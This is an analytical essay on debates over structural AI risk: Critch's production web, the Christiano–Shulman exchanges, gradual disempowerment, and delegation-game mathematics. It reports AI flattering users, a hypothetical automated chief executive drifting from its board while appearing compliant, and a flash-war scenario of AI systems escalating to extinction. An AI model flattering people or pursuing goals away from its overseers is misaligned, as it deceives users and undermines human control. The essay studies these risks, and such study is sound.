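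One commenter used the theory to argue against Critch's scores of 1 out of 10 for preference learning and robustness. In the commenter's view, most governance demands will ask companies to give their systems some vaguely described property, such as being "fair" or "honest". To comply, engineers will have to collect examples of behavior that does and doesn't fit the description, train the system toward the good examples, and make sure the behavior lasts when conditions change. The first two steps are close to preference learning, and the third is robustness. The commenter expected this approach to work within ten years for demands such as stopping language systems from fooling people into thinking they are human.

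This seems right but incomplete. Critch says that technical progress of this kind makes rules easier to impose. He could answer that companies will develop the recipe anyway because their products need it, whereas no product needs a good theory of how humanity should make collective decisions. With that answer, though, the low scores for alignment would depend on his view of company incentives, and his theory about governance demands would do little to support them.

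Another commenter objected that many demands for regulation are bad. Established firms sometimes capture their regulators and use the rules to keep out competitors. Critch, who had praised the European Union's data protection law, replied that he valued it mainly for starting a process by which the public can limit what technology companies do with data. He agreed that researchers should help only with legitimate demands.

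Rules also face obstacles other than feasibility. Bob Work's forecast about autonomous weapons, for instance, rested on rivalry between states. Technical work of the kind Critch describes helps most when the obstacle is ignorance, or a plausible claim of ignorance. Between rival states, it would have to let each side check on the other, which is harder.

### Who will pay for what

Critch made the argument about incentives most directly in 2021, in the discussion under his post on the production web. He imagined a company run by an automated chief executive. At first the system meets regularly with the board, which corrects decisions it dislikes. The meetings make the company slower than its rivals, so the board tells the system to stop holding them. The system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, and the board accepts this. Each company's board wishes the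 others would stop skipping the meetings, but none can arrange it, partly because antitrust law discourages competitors from making such deals.

Companies already want systems that follow instructions, and they will pay many people to build them. No company earns money by solving the bargaining problem between all the boards. Critch therefore thought the best use of one more "deep-thinking researcher" was to work on bargaining, cooperation and mutual governance, though he admitted that cheaper alignment would make the boards less tempted to give up control. In the two-step model of the previous section, he expected companies to make most of the available improvement in alignment anyway, leaving an outsider little to add, while improvements in coordination might not happen without outsiders. Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, who took part in the discussion, thought better alignment of individual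 systems would prevent most such scenarios.

Critch also said he would change his mind if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want. He would then advise additional researchers to work on making alignment cheaper and better.

This had not happened by 2025. That year Google DeepMind published a long technical plan for aligning very capable systems, which included its work on amplified oversight. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after users complained that it flattered them excessively. This is the behavior Critch predicted, since the fault embarrassed the company and it fixed the problem within days.

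The same episode shows a weakness in his test. OpenAI explained that it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users, so an effort to please people had produced the fault. *Who's in Charge?*, the 2026 study of how people use AI assistants, found that users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that had more potential to disempower them, for instance by distorting their beliefs or making decisions for them. A company that tries to satisfy its customers can have little commercial reason to correct a fault they enjoy. That kind of alignment work may have as few paying customers as bargaining does.

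The test also concerns whether companies try, and trying may not be enough. If the remaining problems are hard, an independent researcher could matter a great deal even though thousands of company employees are working on them. The competitive pressure that Critch fears could also lead companies to try less when the stakes are highest, as Uber's engineers did when they switched off the emergency brake. He would probably see that as a reason to reduce the pressure, but it is also a reason not to rely on companies for the alignment work. A better test would be whether companies will pay to remove faults that neither customers nor courts are likely to notice. Their record on that is mixed so far.

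The other half of the argument, that nobody is paid to help rivals bargain, holds up better, though it has exceptions. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models for signs of misalignment and published the results. This was a small step toward the mutual inspection Critch wants, and the companies paid for it themselves, but it didn't commit either of them to any restraint.

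### From research to a healthcare company

Critch's estimates have changed since the 2021 discussion. He then gave at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would race each other into surrendering control of their technology until humanity died out, and at most about a 3 percent chance that a single system would take over the world. The structural route was at least three times as likely. In *My Theory of Change for Working in AI Healthtech*, his 2024 post, the estimates are 50 percent for the structural route and 35 percent for early loss of control, so the structural route is only 1.4 times as likely. The categories don't match exactly, so the comparison is rough, but both estimates have risen steeply, and the one for early loss of control has risen proportionally much more.

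He still chooses his work based on what is neglected. He believes that effective altruists (people who try to find the most useful ways to do good) no longer neglect loss of control, but that hardly any of them are thinking about what happens to human industries afterwards. He puts most of the 35 percent before 2030 and most of the 50 percent between 2030 and 2040. He says he has been fairly good at anticipating problems several years ahead and ought to keep doing that. He still spends one to one and a half days a week on the control problem.

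Critch now favors a remedy that has less to do with research. He thinks humanity could avoid the slow path if countries agreed to give permanent priority to industries that serve humans rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. Companies in those industries would have a commercial interest in keeping people alive and well, and could lobby for it. He describes the aim as regulatory capture by humanity, with people acting as a special interest group against the machines. He thinks effective altruists focus too much on government and technical work and neglect business. As evidence, he argues that the release of ChatGPT did far more to make policymakers aware of advanced AI than all the earlier reports and arguments combined.

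His search for a neglected approach has taken several forms. He worked on controlling AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2015 and 2016, moved to the theory of programs that can read each other's code, and then built video game environments in which agents care for others. He now runs a healthcare company. In a reply under the healthtech post, he said that patients hire it to collect their medical records in one place, research a health question and prepare them for a doctor's appointment, and that its staff build and use AI tools as they work.

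A commenter on the same post doubted that the slow path would have time to matter. Most of the ways the commenter could imagine AI killing everyone within ten years required technology so advanced that someone would use it, deliberately or by accident, to kill people quickly. That would happen before a machine economy could gradually replace them. The objection is strongest against Critch's short timetable. If very capable AI arrives more slowly, or if defenses keep pace with new weapons, gradual replacement has more time to happen.

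Another difficulty with the plan is that a healthcare company serves people only as long as someone pays it to. If wages shrink, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, patients will have less to spend, and the industry will depend on whoever controls the remaining money. Healthcare may therefore need protection from the process that Critch hopes it will slow. He could reply that firms that grow quickly in the next few years will have the wealth and political influence to defend their customers later. That is possible, but one company can't show it, and the hoped-for effect is much larger than anything the company does for its patients.

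### Agreeing not to build

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, co-wrote the 2020 report behind Critch's scores with him. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objected to calling most AI disasters accidents, for much the same reason as Zwetsloot and Dafoe. He also thought the structural account was reason enough for concern by itself, and that it would convince more people than a story about a machine going rogue.

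Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, had drawn a chart in which the central technical task was to write a manual that would let one team build one very capable system safely. Krueger replied that people who coordinated well could indefinitely hold off on building dangerous systems. He thought it would be significantly easier to coordinate on never building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability or better, than on not building it until it was safe. He gave no detailed reason, but a plausible one is that a conditional ban requires every party to accept the same test of safety, and a company that thinks it has passed will want to proceed. An outright ban still needs inspectors and an agreed definition of what is banned, but nobody has to decide whose system is safe enough.

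He also called the usual description of alignment "something between vague and substantively incorrect", and thought more researchers should aim for something less ambitious than Byrnes's manual. Two years later he co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit, Douglas and others. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a concrete plan. A donor can take this as a sign that the problem is neglected, which would make additional funding valuable, or that it is hard to make progress on even with more effort.

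Byrnes thought people might be able to delay AGI for a while but not forever. If so, they would eventually need the manual, which might also help them decide which ways of building AGI to ban first. Krueger himself thought it quite unlikely that the world would coordinate well enough never to build AGI. If he was right, even a successful agreement would mostly buy time, and someone would have to use that time for alignment research.

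## The case for keeping single-system alignment first

Some people who worry about competition between companies and states think alignment research should get priority for talent and money, whether or not AGI is banned. They argue that competition becomes catastrophic mainly when the competing systems don't serve their owners, so fixing that would remove most of the danger, even if competition had helped to cause it.

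Critch's critics developed this case in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The main two were Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, and Carl Shulman, who studies how advanced AI might change economies and states.

### Where a loyal company's profits go

Each company in the production web ends up maximizing production in its own industry. Christiano asked why a company would do that if its systems were loyal to its shareholders. A company with loyal systems would also automate fully, trade with the other automated companies, and produce about as efficiently as any of them. Competition would force it to produce and reinvest, but its owners could still collect the proceeds and spend them on whatever they wanted.

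Christiano therefore thought the story left out a necessary step. Most likely, someone who valued production as a means had handed control to a system that valued it for its own sake, which is ordinary misalignment. He also questioned the ending, in which factories still have electricity while people run out of food and oxygen. If the machines were aligned with people, they should put as much effort into supplying oxygen as electricity.

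Critch answered that the companies had failed to strike a bargain. He argued that companies seeking only more resources tend to beat those that also care about something else, such as people having good relationships with their children, unless everyone agrees to stop competing. He thought this was already happening to some extent, since many workers feel that institutions use them for purposes they don't share. Christiano replied that this showed the economy serving some people better than others, a serious but different complaint, and that it did not explain how companies would come to fail their own shareholders.

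Another commenter found a gap in Christiano's argument. Companies mostly try to raise their share price, which is not the same as benefiting shareholders. A company might raise its share price by poisoning a shareholder's town, trapping customers who also own its stock, or ruining a competitor in which its shareholders have also invested. Christiano could answer that a system properly aligned with its owners would take these harms into account. But it would do so only for its owners, and neighbors without shares would still need a law or an agreement to protect them.

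### The board that stops checking in

Critch's most concrete reply was the story of the automated chief executive whose board cancels its regular meetings because rival boards have cancelled theirs. He called this system highly aligned, since it warns the board and then does as it is told. Christiano called it misaligned, because a system that keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting away from what they want is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. He thought this was roughly what would happen if companies put the machine learning of 2021 in charge with no progress on alignment. He compared the system to someone who takes your belongings and gives them back only when you are there to check.

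This is partly a dispute about a word, but another commenter pointed out that it also involves a factual question about how hard it is to check the system at the meetings. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, the system starts out only slightly misaligned, but even two days is too slow for the market. An agreement among companies to keep holding the meetings would then solve most of the problem. If checking takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, an agreement would help much less, because the boards would meet but couldn't tell what was wrong. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected checks to become much harder as systems improved, and that Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for the market.

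Christiano also thought Critch's advice conflicted with Critch's own story. Critch advised new researchers to leave alignment to companies, which have strong reasons to fund it, but in the story trillion-dollar companies try to make their systems do what they want and fail. Critch had also argued earlier that reliability largely determines when companies release a system, yet the companies in the story adopt less reliable systems because those are more capable. Critch replied that reliability has to reach a threshold, and that companies don't improve it further. By default, he expects the threshold to be whatever preserves the owner's competitive advantage, which may be well short of what human survival requires.

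That reply defends the story but weakens the advice, because alignment researchers outside the companies would have to supply the reliability that systems need to be safe, beyond what they need to sell.

Competition is another reason to keep single-system alignment first. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, pointed out that aligned systems may have to compete with unaligned ones already in use. Any safety method that makes a system noticeably less capable will then lose. Researchers call this loss of capability the alignment tax. Christiano hoped that reducing it would lead companies to align most of the systems they use and leave careless rivals with less of an advantage. So the stronger someone thinks competitive pressure is, the more useful a method with a low alignment tax looks, provided companies don't use the capability it preserves to race faster.

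### What it costs to look after people

Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how many resources it would take to protect human values. Christiano thought it would take so few that competition could not erode those values in any relevant period, unless alignment itself turned out to be hard.

Suppose, he said, that people on average save and reinvest 99 percent of their income, and you save 95 percent because you spend more on living well. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, your share of the world's wealth will have fallen by about half.

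Christiano did not show his calculation. The simplest model assumes that everyone earns the same return and that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved. If the world's wealth grows by a factor *G*, the wealth of someone who saves a fraction *s* grows by a factor of *G* to the power *s*/0.99. With *s* at 0.95 and *G* at 10,000, your wealth grows about 6,900-fold and your share falls to 0.69 of what it was. This loss is smaller than he claimed, which helps his case. To lose half your share, you would have to save only about 91.5 percent.

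| Fraction of income you save | Growth in your wealth | Your share of the world's wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (the average) | 10,000-fold | 1.00 |
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 0.69 |
| 90% | 4,300-fold | 0.43 |
| 80% | 1,700-fold | 0.17 |
| 50% | 105-fold | 0.01 |

The result depends heavily on the cost of looking after people. At 5 percent of income the loss of influence is moderate, but at half of income it is nearly total, although you are still 105 times richer. Christiano argued that the cost is low and brief, because a fixed standard of living becomes a tiny part of a fast-growing economy. If you save 50 percent of income until the economy has grown tenfold, then 95 percent until it has grown 10,000-fold, you keep about 24 percent of your original share, and most of the loss comes in the first stage.

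The example measures the cost of generosity. Critch's boards instead fall behind because supervising a machine takes time, which the model can represent as a lower return. A company that saves as much as its rivals but grows at nine tenths of their speed ends up with 0.40 of its original share. At half their speed it ends up with 0.01, the same as if it had saved only half its income. Christiano's low figure for the cost of human consumption doesn't cover this loss. He would have to answer that a well-aligned system needs little supervision, so the size of the loss would depend on how good alignment research is. The example also leaves out people who start with no wealth and live on wages, the group Kulveit and colleagues worry about most.

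Christiano also thought the erosion would be slow because taxes usually transfer far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little. In his view, countries that cut taxes to attract companies might eventually dominate, but much more slowly than wars typically redistribute property. If competition did lead to disaster, he thought war or a scramble for resources in space was the more obvious route, and that people should discuss treaties to prevent both.

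### Almost aligned, a million times

Critch objected that Christiano treated alignment as a yes-or-no property. He saw it as a matter of degree, which research can improve without making it perfect. He thought it unsafe to treat a number very close to 1 as exactly 1, for the same reason as in his earlier example of a million delegated tasks.

If each of a million operations has a one in 10,000 chance of going wrong, the chance that all of them go well is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, or practically zero. If the failure rate is one in 100 million, the chance that all of them go well is 99 percent.

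But multiplying the chances in this way assumes that failures are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1 percent chance that every copy of a system shares a hidden flaw. With the flaw, each operation fails 1 percent of the time, and without it, none ever fails. The average failure rate is still one in 10,000, but the chance of a million successes is now 99 percent, because that is the chance that the flaw is absent. Copies of one AI model have the same training, so their failures are probably closer to this case than to independent ones. The danger then depends mostly on whether someone finds the flaw before the copies spread.

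The chance of at least one failure is at most the number of operations multiplied by the chance of failure in each. This holds however the failures are related, even if the copies share a flaw. If each operation has a one in 100 million chance of failing, a million operations carry at most a 1 percent chance of any failure.

Critch's figure also depends on the assumption that one failure is enough for catastrophe. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, a million operations produce 100 failures on average. If separate safeguards caught 999 of every 1,000 failures, each independently of the others, the chance that none got through would be about 90 percent. These safeguards include legal ones, such as a regulator that can freeze an automated company's accounts.

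Christiano accepted that alignment is a matter of degree and thought it was even messier than a single number. He didn't think this changed his verdict, because the production web's systems aren't even approximately loyal to their shareholders. Critch considered whether a system aligned well enough might correct its remaining faults, so that errors would shrink over time instead of accumulating. This would have helped Christiano's case, but Critch doubted that many systems would start close enough to alignment for it to work.

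### A few governments with honest advisers

Shulman turned from companies to governments. He put the American economy at more than $20 trillion in 2021, the economies of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together at more than $40 trillion, and China's at more than $14 trillion, out of a world economy of more than $130 trillion. The world figure appears to be adjusted for price differences between countries, unlike the others, so he probably understated how concentrated wealth was. AI and computer chips were even more concentrated. These governments already regulate companies, and even invade small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons.

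Suppose alignment works well enough that a government's own AI won't lie about an approaching catastrophe. Very capable AI advisers would tell the leaders of each major power that uncontrolled competition was likely to kill everyone, including them. The number of governments that mattered would be small enough for them to bargain with each other, and they could slow down considerably and still stay ahead of smaller countries. Within each country, the advisers would help stop any company or AI product that tried to overthrow the government.

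Shulman asked for a modest kind of alignment, in which systems with human-level abilities try to help their users and don't lie to or murder them. He thought this would eliminate "a supermajority of the risk". He also thought competition was the main reason people would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. He accepted much of Critch's account of the cause but disagreed about where to intervene.

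Shulman allowed for exceptions. The United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks despite good advice, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Very capable AI might also let small companies and countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum essay by someone who expects alignment to be solvable, sets a similar condition, concluding that humanity could probably survive if a few governments controlled a handful of superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than any human). Shulman also said that the more important coordination problems seemed to come earlier, between the humans still developing the technology. Honest AI advisers can't help with a race that ends before anyone has built them, so a donor who agrees with him about alignment could still have good reason to fund diplomacy in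 the meantime.

Shulman compared the situation to avoiding nuclear war rather than to limiting climate change. A nuclear war would quickly kill the leaders who started it, whereas most of the damage from climate change comes later and falls on other people. His argument applies best to a threat that an adviser could describe to a president as imminent.

Critch replied with a scenario in which no such moment comes. Two cultures have advanced AI, and both want to preserve human values. Within one of them, a group begins to put efficient business ahead of everything else. The change is small enough that neither side's leaders meet to deal with it. By the time the group has made its country strong enough to threaten the other, the country's leaders can no longer control the group, and the other country lets a similar group grow to keep up. The AI systems do what these groups want, so the misalignment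 is between the groups and everyone else. Critch added the writer Wei Dai's idea that groups whose members all want the same thing can coordinate more easily than groups with mixed values, so the two efficiency-minded groups might work together better than the countries around them.

Christiano asked how they would do this in practice. Suppose the United States and China both make widgets. An American company that gave its best methods to Chinese companies would lose to one that sold them, and selling them would also benefit the United States. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other lower prices if both gained. But loyal companies would make the same deal, so this doesn't explain why machines indifferent to people would have the advantage. Neither persuaded the other, and Critch planned to write another post about the points of confusion.

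### The flash war

The best counterexample to Shulman came from Jesse Clifton, who researches conflict and cooperation between AI systems. Clifton adapted Critch's flash war scenario so that nobody knowingly takes a huge risk and the machines mostly try to do what their side wants.

Leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems because they wrongly believe the systems are excellent at making them. The systems commit themselves to immediate retaliation under certain conditions, tell their leaders, and sincerely persuade them that this is the best strategy and won't lead to disaster. Then something triggers the commitments. The fighting moves too fast for the leaders to step in, or they decide that the systems are still their best hope. Both the leaders and the systems believe throughout that they are doing the right thing, but each side remains unsure how determined the other is, and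 the systems fight on until humanity is extinct or can't recover.

Shulman answered that leaders were unlikely to irreversibly hand over so much control to systems so bad at the job. An AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction should also be reasonably good at predicting whether a launch would end in catastrophe. Bargaining might still fail and destroy both sides, but the leaders should have received realistic odds beforehand, so on average the result shouldn't surprise them.

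Clifton was less sure, because leaders who had seen an AI outperform people in many fields might assume it was equally good at war. Pressure from rivals might lead them to skip the tests that would show otherwise, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders did judge their systems correctly, it might be because researchers on AI cooperation had already built the simulations and inspection tools to test how the systems behave in a conflict. In that case, Shulman's reassurance would depend on the kind of work he considered less urgent.

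The example shows that a loyal adviser can still make honest mistakes, and that making it more loyal won't correct its judgment. Shulman's argument therefore requires systems that are both honest and good at predicting the results of their own bargaining. Alignment research supplies the honesty. It is less clear who will test the systems' judgment, though military organizations would have strong reasons to want it tested.

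Christiano and Critch ended the discussion closer than their opening positions suggested. Christiano claimed only that alignment was among the best ways to deal with misaligned AI, not that it was the most important thing to work on. He supported many other efforts to help society cope, but he ranked multi-agent reinforcement learning and social choice theory low among them and generally preferred work on how existing people and institutions cooperate. Critch was mainly trying to attract newcomers who would otherwise have worked on making AI more capable. He said he didn't want to move existing alignment researchers to other topics unless they were naturally interested. The two still gave different advice to new technical researchers, but they would have agreed on much of a foundation's budget.

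### The argument after *Gradual Disempowerment*

The dispute resumed in 2025 in the discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that the problem it described would not threaten humanity's survival if developers solved single-system alignment. People would ask their AIs where various institutions would lead and reject any that would leave them powerless. Shareholders would vote to keep their companies under control, and the courts could deal with the few organizations that escaped that control. He didn't think this required much cooperation, since people would want to keep their own power out of ordinary selfishness.

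Another participant responded by imagining two competing teams, each made up of humans and an AI. Every week, team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B asks the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. Team A wins, and its humans are no longer in charge. Greenblatt replied that team B's AI could pursue power in exactly the same way and still let its humans decide in the end how to use the resources. Keeping the humans alive would take very few resources, so if the AI is aligned, team B gives up almost nothing.

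Greenblatt then worked out what happens if alignment isn't already solved. Suppose B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and spends one month trying to align its systems, with a 50 percent chance of success. B now needs a lead of more than a month to win, which happens a third of the time, and its alignment attempt succeeds in half of those cases. Its chance of winning with aligned systems is therefore one sixth, compared with one half if alignment were already solved. Greenblatt regarded this loss as a failure of alignment, because solving alignment in advance would have prevented it.

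He thought the disagreement came down to whether keeping AI aligned is a one-time cost or a permanent one. In Christiano's example, a company that loses 5 percent of its wealth once, and then grows as fast as its rivals, keeps 95 percent of its original share. If it instead grows 5 percent more slowly throughout a 10,000-fold expansion, it keeps only 63 percent. The other participant expected assurance to remain costly even with good alignment, because someone has to confirm that each new system is safe, and companies willing to skip that step will move faster.

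A third participant imagined two competing companies that each spend $10,000 a month on workers. One spends half on a single human and half on five automated workers, while the other employs ten automated workers. Investors would choose the second. Greenblatt agreed that most people might lose their jobs. He claimed only that some humans would stay in control and could support the rest cheaply. He put the cost of feeding everyone at about 1 percent of the world's output, which must mean a very basic diet. The other participant pointed out that keeping everyone as comfortable as they are today would cost close to all of today's output, and that this would fall to 1 percent only after the economy had grown a hundredfold.

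This defense is narrower than the one in 2021, when Christiano mostly wanted to know how companies would stop benefiting their shareholders. By 2025, Greenblatt conceded that a small group might end up with most of the power, but argued that this was different from machines having it. Anyone who counts nearly everyone permanently losing influence as a catastrophe will find this defense much less reassuring. The podcast host Rob Wiblin raised with David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, the point that if people own all the AIs, the profits go to people, so humans as a whole don't lose income. Duvenaud thinks ordinary competition would still produce a race to the bottom, even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned.

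People also disagreed about whom a system should be aligned with. Someone defending the paper replied that the convincing versions of its argument don't need any misalignment, if alignment means that a system does what its developer wants and approves of. If alignment means doing what humanity would want after careful reflection, then solving it would solve the problem, but hardly anyone uses the word that way. Greenblatt (2025), *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, proposes something in between. Every person would have a capable AI representative, aligned with them, that would invest their money, warn them when a company or government was slipping out of its owners' or voters' control, and point out their mistakes.

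Companies might not build such representatives by themselves, so Greenblatt proposed a law or industry norm requiring them to open their models to outside developers. Those developers could retrain the models and compete to align them better with users, but uses such as making biological weapons would stay restricted. He wrote the post in about an hour and a half and warned that its ideus were rough. Still, they show that the case for single-system alignment now includes regulation, because the system has to be loyal to its user even when its developer would prefer otherwise.

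Commenters doubted that this would work. One thought that large companies and governments with skilled staff would use AI better than ordinary people until it could do most of the thinking, and that by then ordinary people would already have lost their power. It was also unclear what a representative could bargain with on behalf of a worker whose labor nobody needed. Another commenter thought this argument treated the powerful as a single group, when rival parties, companies and agencies would also have good models and would often block each other.

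Kulveit's main objection in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025) is that states and corporations pursue their own goals and would have AI working for them too. Kulveit still thinks representatives would help somewhat, but expects people to need a state designed to keep its citizens powerful. Another of the paper's co-authors was less certain in a comment under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, and said the answer depended on whether collective problems become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. For example, if local governments in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to make irreversible threats first.

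Greenblatt also put alignment first because he thinks misaligned AI is quite likely to disempower everyone, while he doubts that gradual disempowerment would. That is an objection to the structural view itself, so an argument about timing carries more weight for someone who accepts the view. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that an AI takeover or a coup might become obvious only when it was too late to resist, while a gradual process gives people time to study it and respond, possibly with help from capable AI. Researchers can therefore put off much of the work on the gradual problem. Critch's own dates fit this order, since he expects most of the risk of early loss of control to come first.

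The problem with waiting is that the process may make people less able to respond to it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments will have less reason to listen to citizens as they come to depend less on citizens' work and taxes. People could put off research without losing much, but laws that need pressure from workers and voters may be much harder to pass later.

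## The case that alignment is necessary but not sufficient

Many people who disagree about where the next researcher should go, such as Critch and Shah, could agree that alignment is necessary but not sufficient. The phrase means that AI safety needs alignment and that alignment is not enough. It is easily misread as also meaning that the next person or dollar should go to something else.

### Needed, enough and next

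Alignment is necessary if the future can't go well without it. That is true only if somebody builds very capable AI, since under the permanent ban Krueger had in mind, people could survive without ever learning to align such systems. Alignment is sufficient if solving it would make the risk acceptably low without special effort on anything else. It is the top priority if one more unit of effort would reduce the risk more there than anywhere else.

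Nearly every combination of these claims is consistent. Alignment could be necessary, or even sufficient, without being the next priority, because companies are already paying thousands of people to work on it. It could also be insufficient and still be the next priority, because when two things are both needed, the one that is easier to get done should come first. Only "alignment is enough" and "something else is needed" contradict each other. Anyone who thinks survival requires a treaty has to deny that alignment is enough, but can still think alignment is the next priority.

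Whether alignment is enough also depends on how much risk a person will accept. In a reply to Christiano under the 2020 post, Critch said he wanted existential risk below 3 percent, or below 1 percent. Shulman claimed that modest alignment would remove most of the risk. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and alignment would remove four fifths of it. The remaining 10 percent would be far too high for Critch. But if no other project came close to removing 40 percentage points, alignment would still be the best thing to fund, even though it would be insufficient.

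### Delegation games

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) analyze mathematically whether alignment is sufficient. In a delegation game, each of several principals hands every decision to its own agent. Each combination of the agents' choices gives a payoff to every agent and every principal. An agent follows its own payoffs, which may differ from its principal's.

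In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car scores 6 on the motorway and 2 on the beach road. If both cars take the same road, each loses 3 points on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both go there and score 3. The first car's passenger would have preferred the beach road. On the crowded motorway the passengers get 2 and 3. If the first car had taken the beach road instead, they would have got 4 and 6, which is double the average payoff.

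Better alignment would probably fix this case. If each car's goals exactly matched its passenger's, the best arrangement would be stable, because neither car could gain by switching roads. The opposite arrangement, worth 3 to each passenger, would also be stable, so the cars might still need a way to coordinate on the better one.

Sourbut and colleagues score four properties of such a game from 0 to 1.

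| Property | What it measures | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment (IA) | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's | Identical preferences |
| Individual capability | How much of the payoff within its reach an agent gets, given what the others do | The agent always makes its best reply |
| Collective alignment | How similar the agents' preferences are to each other's | Identical preferences |
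| Collective capability (CC) | How much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents collect | All of it |

Doubling all of someone's payoffs doesn't change which option they prefer, so the method converts payoffs to a common scale before comparing them. On one version of that scale, the first car's individual alignment is 1/3 and the second's is 5/6.

Any one of the four scores can take any value while the other three stay fixed. This result is about which games are possible, so it leaves open whether research that makes real AI systems serve their owners better would also make them better at bargaining with each other.

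The main theorem puts a ceiling on the principals' loss, meaning the gap between their average payoff and the best average available to them:

loss ≤ (4*K*/*n*) × Σ *mᵢ*(1 − IA*ᵢ*) + *r* × [(*E* − *E′*) + (1 − CC)(*B* − *E*)] + *R*

The first term is the loss from disloyalty. There are *n* principals, *mᵢ* reflects how widely principal *i*'s payoffs vary, and *K* depends on how one measures the distance between preferences. The second term is the loss from the agents failing to get what they themselves want. *B* is the best average payoff available to the agents. *E* is their average payoff in the worst equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a situation in which no agent can gain by changing its choice alone. *E′* is the same average when the agents make mistakes. *E* − *E′* is then the loss from mistakes, and (1 − CC)(*B* − *E*) is the loss from failing to cooperate. The factor *r* converts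 the agents' payoffs into the principals'.

The remainder, *R*, arises when the agents give some principals more weight than others. Suppose two agents can choose an outcome that gives their principals 4 each, or one that gives them 6 and 1. If the first agent counts its principal's payoffs double, the agents' payoffs add up to 12 for the equal outcome and 13 for the unequal one, so they choose the unequal one. The principals' average payoff falls from 4 to 3.5, even though each agent ranks every option exactly as its principal does and the agents cooperate perfectly.

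If every score is 1 and the agents weigh their principals fairly, the loss is zero, so the conditions are jointly sufficient. Sourbut and colleagues also call them necessary, which is true if the aim is to guarantee zero loss. When the conditions aren't met, the ceiling on the loss allows a loss but doesn't require one, so badly aligned agents could still produce a good result by luck.

They also construct games in which perfectly loyal and competent agents lose almost everything. In one, the agents end up with 0.01 each when they could have had 0.99, and other payoffs bring the loss as close to total as one likes. Similar preferences don't always help. In a version of the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price and the lower bidder gets a small bonus. The players' interests become almost identical as the number of possible prices grows, but each still gains by slightly undercutting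 the other, so they bid each other down to the lowest price.

Sourbut and colleagues tested the theory in simulations of randomly generated games. They raised one score at a time from 0 to 1 while holding the other three at 0.9, and generated 25 games with about ten possible outcomes at each step. The principals' average payoff rose with every score. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. The trends held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the ceiling was looser in those larger games.

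These simulations used no AI systems. The program picked outcomes that matched the assumed capabilities, so the results test the mathematics but provide little evidence about how real agents behave. In a second experiment, Sourbut and colleagues tried to estimate the scores from a limited sample of outcomes, and alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. An observer can compare two sets of preferences directly, but judging how well agents cooperate requires knowing what else they could have achieved. A funder who wanted evidence of progress would face the same difficulty.

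Several papers make the point without the mathematics. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that a system can be perfectly aligned with a specification and still take part in harmful group behavior, and *Interactive Alignment* (2026) asks whether alignment can persist as a property of a whole population of agents. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) claims that aligned agents can form misaligned groups, but concedes that none of the studies it cites as evidence shows that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The delegation model avoids that problem by assuming perfect alignment, but it includes no real agents.

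### A prisoner's dilemma between two owners

Suppose two companies each have an AI agent that can either hold back or race. If both hold back, each company gets 3. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1.

A loyal agent cares only about its own company's payoff. Racing earns 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Two loyal and competent agents therefore both race, and each company gets 1 when it could have had 3. In the formula, the individual scores are all 1, the agents make no mistakes, and the loss can be at most 3 − 1 = 2, which is exactly what the companies lose.

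Now suppose each agent adds the other company's payoff, multiplied by a weight *w*, to its own company's. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3 + 3*w* and racing is worth 5, so holding back is at least as good when *w* is 2/3 or more. If the rival races, holding back is worth 5*w* and racing is worth 1 + *w*, so holding back is at least as good when *w* is 1/4 or more. If ties go to holding back, agents with a weight of at least 2/3 always hold back, and both companies are better off.

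Agents that are less generous but not purely selfish can leave one company worse off than two purely selfish agents would. An agent that gives its rival's payoff a weight of 1/2 races if its rival holds back and holds back if its rival races. The game then has stable outcomes in which one company gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

| Agents | Stable outcome | Payoffs to the companies |
|---|---|---|
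| Loyal, with no way to make a deal | Both race | 1 and 1 |
| Weight of 1/2 on the other company | One races and one holds back | 5 and 0 |
| Weight of 2/3 or more on the other company | Both hold back | 3 and 3 |
| Loyal, able to sign a binding agreement | Both sign and hold back | 3 and 3 |
| Loyal, facing a certain fine of more than 2 for racing | Both hold back | 3 and 3 |

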